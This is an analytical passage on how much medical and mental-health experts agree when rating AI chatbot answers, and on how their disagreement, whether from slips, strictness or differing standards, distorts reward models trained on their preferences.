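Across all the scales that Jafari and colleagues used, the psychiatrists' ICC(2,1) was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525 for the average of three raters' scores, which matches the ICC(2,k) in the paper. Averaging eight psychiatrists' scores would give 0.746 and averaging nine would give 0.768, so a developer who wanted a reliability of 0.75 would need nine psychiatrists to rate every reply. A reliability of 0.90 would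 require 25.

The formula assumes that each extra rater is a random draw from the same population, and that raters depart from the common view independently of one another. If all nine psychiatrists had trained at the same clinic and learned the same mistake there, averaging their ratings would not remove it. The mistake would even raise the ICC, because item variance includes every difference between items that the raters perceive in common, whether or not it is real.

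A profession may also have two schools of thought, one of which would give a certain kind of reply a 4 and the other a 2. As the panel grows, the average settles near 3. This score is highly reliable by the formula, although no psychiatrist on the panel would have given it.

### Where the thresholds come from

Papers usually describe a coefficient with a word such as "fair" or "good". For kappa, most use the bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Krippendorff proposed cut-offs for alpha. The ICC has two competing scales, one from the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti and a stricter one from Terry Koo and Mae Li.

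| Coefficient | Proposed by | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.67 unreliable; 0.67–0.80 acceptable for tentative conclusions; 0.80 and above good |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
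| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent |

These bands are conventions. Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, which sets out both ICC scales, adds that no ICC value is a standard for acceptable reliability. An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on one scale and good on the other. HealthBench's 0.38 is "fair", but that category is not based on the harm a chatbot might do after training on such labels.

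Caban argues that Landis and Koch's bands have no special authority in AI evaluation and suggests requiring higher agreement when the stakes are higher. Exploratory work would need an alpha of at least 0.67, ratings of safety or bias 0.70, and scores that decide whether a system is deployed 0.80. The principle is sensible, but the 0.70 and 0.80 thresholds are his own proposals.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the agreement between experts as the benchmark for a language model. This avoids describing agreement with arbitrary words. But it makes the test easiest where the experts agree least, so a model can match the benchmark on a question that nobody answers consistently.

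### What studies of experts report

Many studies publish no agreement figure. Bologna and colleagues found that only four of 14 earlier studies in which experts rated answers to clinical questions reported agreement. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

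OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies in conversations about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but does not say how many clinicians judged each reply or how many replies they considered desirable. The second number is needed to estimate kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, 71–77% agreement corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved of three-quarters, it corresponds to a kappa between 0.23 and 0.39.

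The other percentage comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a human expert and one by an AI system, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and three graders judged each AI output. Two graders counted as agreeing fully if they made the same choice, half if only one called a tie, and not at all if they picked different winners. Average agreement was 70.8%.

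Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance because they considered kappa and alpha less applicable to ordered scores such as win, tie and loss. This isn't a strong reason, because weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha exist for ordered scores. If each side had won half the comparisons, with no ties, chance agreement would have been 50% and chance-corrected agreement about 0.42.

The correction would also change how OpenAI's automatic grader compares with the professionals. The grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the agreement between humans. Under the same assumption, its corrected figure is 0.31, about a quarter lower than the humans' 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that graders agreed most about the weakest AI systems, which they explain by saying that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's.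 That is plausible, but agreement would rise even if the graders' judgement were no sharper, because graders who each prefer the human's work nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time by chance.

Kumar and colleagues did correct for chance agreement. Three experts in communication read 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, and answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes. People had written the supportive replies, so the study shows how experts judge empathy, not AI systems. Weighted kappa had a median of 0.58 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across questions. The experts agreed well about whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77) and poorly about whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29).

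In a Japanese study, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Eight to ten experts rated each session on five scales, without first practising together. Agreement between the experts, measured by ICC(2,1), was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales, including empathy and overall quality. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which rated how well the counsellor dealt with the client's arguments against changing.

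| Study | Task | Raters | Agreement | Correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Judge AI replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable | Psychiatrists and psychologists; number per reply not stated | 71–77% (percent agreement) | None stated |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare AI work with a professional's | Three per AI output | 70.8% (percent agreement, half credit for ties) | No |
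| Bologna and colleagues | Rate whether answers by two AI models and by physicians were correct | Six physicians, three per answer | 0.74 (Randolph's kappa) | Yes, assuming equal odds for each category |
| Kumar and colleagues | Rate empathy in replies written by people | Three | median 0.58 (weighted kappa) | Yes |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Rate AI counselling sessions | 15, with 8–10 per session | 0.20–0.26 on four scales, 0.03 on the fifth (ICC(2,1)) | Yes; unrelated ratings would average zero |

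This table does not show that physicians agree more than counsellors do. Bologna and colleagues' raters used three categories, so a Randolph's kappa of 0.74 corresponds to about 83% agreement. At that level of agreement, Fleiss's kappa would be about 0.06 if nine ratings in ten fell into one category and the rest split evenly between the other two.

The two empathy studies can be compared more fairly, because a weighted kappa that penalizes disagreements by their squared size is nearly the same quantity as a single-rater ICC. But every chance-corrected coefficient depends on how much the items differ. Kumar and colleagues used conversations from four separate collections. In Kiuchi and colleagues' sessions, the same language model played every client, and the experts found these clients compliant and repetitive. The clients rarely argued against changing, which left little to rate on the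 fifth scale and probably explains much of why its coefficient was only 0.03. Equally skilled experts could have produced a much higher coefficient on a more varied set of sessions.

Papers can also report the reliability of the raters' average score, which looks far better than that of a single rater. For the four more reliable scales, Kiuchi and colleagues give averaged ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84. These values correspond, by the Spearman–Brown formula, to an average over all 15 experts. A typical session had nine raters, for whom the formula gives roughly 0.69 to 0.76. The paper warns that its averaged figures are not direct estimates for the scores it used, but a reader who looks only at those figures will miss the warning.

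### Three kinds of noise

A low coefficient shows that experts differ but gives little information about how. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer terms for describing these differences. They call unwanted variation in professional judgement "noise" and classify it by source.

Level noise is a stable difference in strictness between raters, and corresponds to rater variance in the ICC formula. The two psychiatrists who rated the same answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 2, 2, 2, 3 differ only in strictness. Pattern noise is a difference in how raters respond to particular cases. Two doctors may be equally strict on average, yet one consistently marks down answers that recommend a certain drug, while the other marks down answers that omit it. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgement of the same case at different times, as when Lin and colleagues' experts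 changed their scores after three months.

In most studies each expert rates each item once, so the residual variance includes both pattern noise and occasion noise. To separate them, researchers have to ask the same expert to rate the same item again, preferably after she has forgotten her first answer. Few do this on a useful scale. Bologna and colleagues had each physician repeat six answers in each of two formats and found the sample too small to support a recommendation.

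Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's marks to level noise and 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together. The second figure is too high because their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the figure includes real differences between good and bad answers. As a rough correction, if the kappa of 0.38 means that physicians share about 38% of the variation, noise of every kind accounts for about 62%.

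Nearly all of that noise is still something other than strictness, which limits what a developer can gain by asking for comparisons instead of scores. When a physician compares two answers, her strictness cancels out because it applies equally to both, but her dislike of a particular drug does not if only one answer recommends it.

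## Why experts disagree about the same answer

Suppose a second paediatrician reads the two answers about the four-year-old's fever and picks B, which tells the parent to drive to the emergency department now. She may have made a mistake, perhaps misreading the child's age at the end of a long shift, and would pick A tomorrow. Or she may have filled in a missing detail. The parent didn't say whether the child is drinking or playing, and a doctor who imagines a limp, dehydrated child will sensibly prefer B. The two answers might also seem so close in quality that a small detail decides her choice. Finally, she may believe that a chatbot should always send worried parents to a hospital because it can't examine anyone, which is a professional standard she would apply again next week.

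The developer receives the same click in all four cases, but each needs a different response. They can catch a slip by repeating the question and fill a gap in information by adding details to the prompt. A close call may not need settling, since either answer would serve the parent. Neither repeating the question nor adding details resolves a difference in standards. Hiring more paediatricians would show how many hold each view, but not which view the chatbot should learn.

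Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about the main cause of disagreement. Jafari and colleagues attribute the low agreement among their three psychiatrists to different professional standards. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the HealthBench marks and found that which physician did the marking made hardly any difference, and that missing information was the best-supported cause.

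### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from invented users with problems ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. For example, one drinker only hints at a change in his evenings, while another admits to drinking far more than before. Four AI models answered each message, for a total of 360 answers.

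The three psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. The researchers chose them to differ in specialty, patients and theoretical orientation, which makes disagreement more likely than in a panel picked at random. They spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the agreement on each factor, as a single-rater ICC, and the average score each psychiatrist gave.

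| Factor | ICC(2,1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

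All eight coefficients are in Cicchetti's "poor" band. The two for harm may be low partly because C scored most answers near the maximum, which left little variation to agree on.

Disagreement also depended on the subject. On average, a psychiatrist's score for an answer about suicidal thoughts differed by 0.598 points from the panel's mean for that answer, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because one might expect experts to agree most where mistakes can be fatal. They suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk and disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be. They write in their abstract that disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but answers that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more, at 0.602.

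The ranking is uncertain. Each category contains only about 36 answers, and the confidence interval for the gap between suicide and ADHD runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points. The comparison also pairs one of the highest of the ten categories with the lowest, and selecting categories this way makes the gap look more convincing than it is.

After the psychiatrists rated the answers, the researchers interviewed each of them for up to an hour and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe answer as a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another. Since a chatbot has no information about who is reading, C wanted it to state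 that it is an AI system and not a professional.

This last demand led to the sharpest split in the study. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and recommended professional help, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A had rated 4, but that is close to C's overall rate of 92%, so A's score hardly helps to predict C's.

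### How far the three outlooks explain the scores

The wording of the scale probably caused some of this split. Jafari and colleagues define a 2 on boundaries as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where appropriate. An answer that refers the user to a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI system fits half the description of a 2 and half that of a 4, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half counted more. With separate scales for disclosure and overstepping, A and C might have given the same answer identical scores on both. They would still have disagreed about how much disclosure matters, but the ratings would have shown that this was the dispute.

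C's scores also don't fit the paper's account of C's outlook. The rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm on one harm scale and no likelihood of harm on the other, so C, who gave the highest scores on both, saw the least danger of the three raters. Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more harm, and conclude that C found the answers both the most dangerous and the least helpful. On that reading, C would have judged the typical answer close to lethal. C's scores may still be coherent, because an answer can be both harmless and cold, but they don't show the consistent severity that the paper describes. The other two raters' scores don't match their outlooks neatly either, since B, the advocate of engagement, saw the most harm.

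Most of the disagreement on boundaries comes from stable differences in how strictly the three psychiatrists scored. Their scores differed from the panel's mean for the same answer by an average of 0.77 points. If each psychiatrist had given every answer their own average score (3.82, 3.54 or 2.13), the average difference would still have been 0.69. On active listening, the actual difference was 0.43, and the same calculation gives only 0.14. The three were about equally strict there but disagreed about which answers were good, which could reflect mistakes or close judgments as easily as different clinical philosophies.

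Jafari and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities, because no psychiatrist rated an answer twice. If outlook drives the ratings, two safety-minded psychiatrists should agree with each other more than either does with C, but the panel cannot test this because it has only one psychiatrist of each outlook. Strictness alone is not evidence of a philosophy. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of four raters scored chatbots' recognition of delusions at 2.47 on average, while the other three averaged 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, and at least 0.91 among the other three. The rater could have differed on principle or read the instructions slightly differently.

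The interviews support the explanation that experts disagree because their outlooks differ, but they took place after the scoring, and the researchers searched them for reasons behind patterns they had already found. Lin and colleagues' experts also described their criteria afterwards, and those descriptions did not help a model predict their scores. C's account of boundaries is more credible than most because it describes a simple rule that fits 332 scores. No comparable rule links the experts' outlooks to the other seven factors.

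The psychiatrists also said they had to judge a single answer to a stranger without knowing the person's history or observing their posture and tone of voice, as they would in a clinic. B pointed out that the same answer could help one patient and harm another, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical standards could therefore disagree about the same answer.

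Agreement is also low where rival schools of therapy are unlikely to be the reason. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated 288 answers to questions about diabetes patients' glucose readings. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.154 for a chatbot's answers and 0.045 for clinicians' own. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians and ten laypeople rated AI models' medical answers on different scales. The reliability of the average score was 0.49 for the clinicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, who had no professional standards to disagree about.

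### What 60,896 physicians' marks show

The HealthBench marks allow a much larger test. Borgohain and Mariathas define a case as one AI answer paired with one criterion, such as whether the AI asks for information it needs. There are 29,511 cases and 34 criteria, and in 94% of cases exactly two physicians marked whether the answer met the criterion.

Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the marks into three parts:

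| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some are stricter) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The last row mixes noise with real differences between answers, because the model has no term for the case. If one answer asks for the missing information and another doesn't, and both physicians mark each answer correctly, the resulting variance is also included in that row.

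The disagreement rate lets us separate the two. When two physicians mark the same case, the squared difference between their marks is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. They disagree about 22% of the time, so the average squared difference is 0.22 and the variance within a case is half that, 0.11. Strictness contributes only 0.004 of this, so nearly all of it is in the last row of the table. The rest of that row, roughly 0.04 of the 0.148, is variation between answers that the physicians agree about. Disagreement of every kind makes up about 61% of the total variance, which matches the rough estimate from kappa.

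Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict where physicians disagree, and mostly failed. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained about 1% of the variation. A model that used the full text of the question, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

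### Borderline answers

The quality of the answer was one of two things that did help to predict disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of marks that were "met". Physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases where that share was below half, but in only 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted curve for disagreement peaks at middling quality.

Some of this pattern is mathematically inevitable, because chance agreement is lowest when half the marks are "met". Excluding each case from its own quality measure reduces this problem. Quality then explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement, a small effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clearly bad answers were also rare, since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so there is less evidence that physicians agree about them.

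Melanoma diagnosis is a clearer example of experts disagreeing when conditions are easy to confuse. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, each member of an expert panel read the same 792 slides. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, which is easy to confuse with slightly milder or more severe conditions. The panel could not reach a majority on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with less than 3.5% of the thicker ones.

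The pathologists on the panel also used different thresholds. One diagnosed non-invasive melanoma on 4.7% of the slides and another on 18.6%. This difference affects only slides near the threshold, not those that everyone considers plainly invasive, so disagreements often arise from borderline quality and different standards together. Similarly, two paediatricians could agree about almost every answer in an easy set of fever questions and about far fewer in a hard set.

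A finer rating scale gives experts more thresholds to disagree about. Bologna and colleagues found that a "partially agree" option made physicians' ratings more variable without adding useful information, so they reduced their five-point scale to three points. This makes sense if the developer only needs to know whether an answer is acceptable, but it would be a mistake if the reward model is supposed to learn the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

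### Missing information

The other predictor was missing information. For some of the questions, HealthBench's physicians had recorded in a separate exercise what kind of uncertainty was present. A question has reducible uncertainty if it leaves out facts or is ambiguously worded, and irreducible uncertainty if medicine itself has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels:

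| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of experts disagreeing are 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, with no uncertainty and 28 to 72, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about two and a half.

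Real medical ambiguity had no effect on disagreement, possibly because doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it. A missing fact can cause disagreement because each doctor may fill it in without noticing. If one assumes that a feverish child is drinking normally and another doesn't, they grade the same answer as if it responded to different questions.

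The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of it would remain even if evaluations had better questions. That figure understates how much better questions could help. Physicians disagreed on 19% of these cases. If supplying the missing facts reduced disagreement on incomplete questions to the 13% seen elsewhere, the overall rate would also fall to 13%, eliminating almost a third of disagreements. The 3.4% figure is low because the labels are poor at predicting which particular cases physicians will disagree on, even though physicians disagree twice as often on the questions labeled incomplete.

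This estimate assumes that the missing facts cause the disagreement, which the comparison cannot prove. Physicians may have judged incomplete questions by different criteria. They disagreed in 30% of cases about seeking context but only 19% of cases about hedging, so different criteria could explain some of the gap. A direct test would be to show physicians the same answer with and without the missing fact.

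Developers also can't fill in the missing details in every question, because real users leave things out and a chatbot has to learn how to respond when they do. But developers can tell the raters what to assume. If both paediatricians know they are judging an answer for a parent about whom nothing else is known, neither has to make up details about the child.

### Why the rater matters in one study and hardly at all in the other

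Physician identity accounts for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, whereas differences between the three psychiatrists rating boundaries outweigh all other sources of variance. The choice of raters partly explains this contrast. Jafari and colleagues selected psychiatrists with different orientations, and one unusual rater would make up a third of their panel. HealthBench had 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven of them as outliers, but removing the seven physicians' marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

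The psychiatrists also had more room to differ. Each had to decide what deserved a 2 on a five-point scale for boundaries, whereas a HealthBench physician answers yes or no on whether a response meets a criterion that other physicians have already agreed on.

How the two studies measure strictness also matters. Borgohain and Mariathas give each physician a single level of strictness across all 34 criteria. By that method, psychiatrist C would look fairly ordinary. C rated answers 1.41 points lower than B did on boundaries but higher on harm, and C's average over all eight factors was only 0.12 points lower. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.82 on boundaries but 0.08 when the eight factors are combined. Measuring only general strictness will miss most of what distinguishes an expert who is especially strict on one factor.

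Borgohain and Mariathas briefly report a test of whether particular physicians respond differently to particular criteria. The term they added for this accounted for about 8% of the total variance, half of what had been attributed to the criterion. General strictness accounted for 2.4%. Together, the two make up about 10% of the total variance and roughly a sixth of the variance due to disagreement, so professional standards matter more in HealthBench than the 2.4% figure suggests. Their true share could be higher still, because a standard that applies only to certain patients or drugs would remain in the unexplained variance.

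Even so, the larger study gives little support to the idea that a few coherent philosophies explain most expert disagreement. Stable differences between physicians appear to be a minor cause when a developer asks narrow questions, but one expert's principle can dominate the ratings when the question is a broad one about how a chatbot should behave.

### When an expert judges the same case twice

Some of the unexplained disagreement may be slips. HealthBench data cannot show how much, because no physician marked a case more than once. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of their unexplained variance, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

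In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) had pathologists from eight American states diagnose 60 breast biopsies, then diagnose the same slides again at least nine months later. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that the pathologists gave the same diagnosis both times for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancers confined to the milk ducts) and only 53% of atypia cases (abnormal cells that are not yet cancer).

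Pathologists diagnosing atypia were only slightly more likely to repeat their own earlier diagnosis than to match a panel of experts. 2 Minute Medicine's *Agreement between pathologists on interpretation of breast biopsies about 75%* describes a trial in which 115 pathologists each diagnosed a set of 60 slides, and researchers compared their diagnoses with those of a three-expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time overall and 48% of the time for atypia. If they disagreed mainly because some had firm but different standards, they would have matched their own earlier diagnoses much more often. Comparing the two rates of agreement is rough, because a panel's consensus is not the same as another individual's opinion.

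These percentages also depend on which slides the researchers choose. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, pathologists would disagree about only 8% of single slides, mostly those with atypia or carcinoma in situ. A trial that includes many difficult slides will find much more disagreement than occurs in ordinary practice. AI developers probably also choose a high share of difficult questions, because they have little reason to pay experts to answer obvious ones.

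Experts also differ in how consistently they repeat their own judgments. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two observers each classified a set of breast ultrasound scans twice. Kappa between the first and second classifications was 0.64 for one observer and 0.83 for the other.

For yes-or-no marks, a developer can estimate how much disagreement comes from occasion noise by dividing the rate at which experts contradict themselves by the rate at which they contradict each other. HealthBench's physicians contradicted each other 22% of the time. If they reversed their own marks 11% of the time, occasion noise would explain half of the disagreement. If they reversed 22%, it would explain all of it, leaving no role for differences in standards or imagined patients. The 20% to 40% that Borgohain and Mariathas propose corresponds to reversing between 6%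 and 12% of marks. That is plausible, but atypia is an unusually difficult category in a visual task, and reading a chatbot's answer may be quite different. Having each expert mark a hundred or so answers again a few weeks later would give a much better estimate than pathology can.

### Whether discussion can settle the matter

When experts disagree, researchers often have them discuss the case and settle on a final label, which is called adjudication. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists, but as psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They add that the disagreement came from principles, so adjudication would require one psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy. The researchers had already held a 90-minute calibration, and they argue that a much longer one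 might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

The second and third arguments are strong, but only for disagreements where discussion wouldn't uncover a fact that settles the issue, such as the one between A and C about disclaimers. The study doesn't show how many disagreements were of that kind, and it didn't try adjudication. It also acknowledges in its list of limitations that more refined calibration might address some of the remaining differences, which fits poorly with its conclusion that they are irreducible.

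Spring Health, an American mental health company, tried to improve agreement among raters. Its VERA-MH project tests how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations on five dimensions. Their safety ratings were inconsistent, which Belli and colleagues took as a sign that raters needed more structured training and calibration. The company then rewrote the rubric as a form with 30 specific items. It trained the raters, checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback.

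Clinicians in another study agreed well on suicide risk, the subject that had sharply divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations, with three rating each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on 75% of the 450 judgements, so about 83% of pairs agreed. But in 27.5% of the pairs that disagreed, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

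The raters, conversations, rubric and available ratings all changed between the two trials, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so they may have shared habits that outside clinicians lack. Jafari and colleagues' objection that calibration can produce conformity also applies to the feedback between batches. Still, the second trial is good evidence that clinicians can rate such conversations consistently.

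Experts can also agree well in a field with its own traditions. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored how AI models and doctors had handled real cases. The reliability of their average score ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, which corresponds to 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. Agreement was highest on diagnosis and lowest on instructions for taking the medicine. A diagnosis is easier to judge definitively than empathy, so the contrast with psychiatry reflects the questions asked as much as the experts.

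A detailed rubric like Spring Health's can also hide a dispute about standards. It instructs clinicians to mark a chatbot down if it doesn't explicitly tell or remind the user that it is an AI system, but it classifies the omission as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both apply that rule and give the same rating. A would think it too strict and C might think it too mild, but neither opinion would appear in the data. The company drew on research, clinical guidelines and comments from outside experts to settle the question when it wrote the rubric. *VERA-MH* (2026) expects the rubric to change as the consensus on best practice does. An alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but they might have disagreed about whether to adopt it.

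## What disagreement does to the reward model

The same amount of disagreement between the two paediatricians can leave the reward model's ranking of the fever answers unchanged or change which answer ranks first, depending on why they disagree.

### Slips

Suppose answer A's true score is one point higher than B's, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that 73% of careful judgements favour A. If experts click the wrong button in one comparison out of five, A keeps 80% of the votes meant for it and gains 20% of those meant for B, which gives 58.5% + 5.4% = 63.9%. A reward model fitted to these votes learns a score difference of log(0.639 / 0.361), or about 0.57, so it still ranks A first but with little more than half the true gap.

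Larger differences in score shrink more. A true difference of 3 becomes 1.22, and no learned difference can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that everyone prefers will win only 80% of its comparisons. A dangerous answer and a merely poor one can therefore get similar scores. If the rate of slips is the same for every pair, though, the answers are still ranked in the right order.

Slips also make the scores harder to estimate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studdies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper corrects the training formula for a known rate of flipped labels, ε, and proves that the remaining error is at most proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε), divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. For the same guarantee as with no flips, a developer needs about 2.8 times as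 many comparisons when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. In practice the developer also has to estimate ε.

### Differences in strictness

A formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows how level noise and pattern noise affect a comparison. An expert's opinion of an answer is its true score r plus her personal bias b, and she picks A if

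r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B)

Only the difference between her two biases affects the choice. If she takes two points off everything, b(A) and b(B) are both −2 and cancel out.

Differences in strictness cancel only when one expert judges both answers. Suppose that A deserves a 7 and B a 6, that half the experts deduct two points, and that the developer has a different, randomly chosen expert score each answer. One time in four, a strict expert will score A and a lenient one B, so A gets a 5 and B a 6. If the developer converts these scores into comparisons, the label will then favor B, although every expert would have preferred A. A two-point deduction is realistic, given that the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed by 1.69 on one scale.

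Training directly on the scores avoids the conversion, but differences in raters' strictness can still bias the reward model. These differences average out when there are many randomly assigned raters. But if one strict cardiologist rates all the answers about hearts, the reward model will learn to score those answers lower.

A single expert's comparisons still reflect her dislike of particular kinds of answer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the effects of such dislikes vary independently from one comparison to the next, in a bell-shaped distribution. Under that assumption, the share of experts who dissent indicates how close two answers are in quality. Without it, the formula treats the number of experts who prefer an answer as a measure of how much the choice matters. For example, the reward gap is about 3 if 95% of doctors prefer the answer that spells a drug's name correctly, but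 0.4 if they split 60–40 over whether to send a child to hospital, however much is at stake.

### Differences in standards

A hypothetical example has three new answers about a feverish child. The advice in A is to watch the child at home, in B to phone a nurse today, and in C to drive to the emergency department. In this example, 60% of paediatricians want to avoid unnecessary visits and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want a professional to assess every such child and rank them B, C, A. A developer collects the same large number of comparisons for each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry model.

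| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A wins both of its majority votes, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of paediatricians prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its total predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for reward models with hidden context, meaning anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input. Here, the hidden context is the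 paediatrician's school of thought. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

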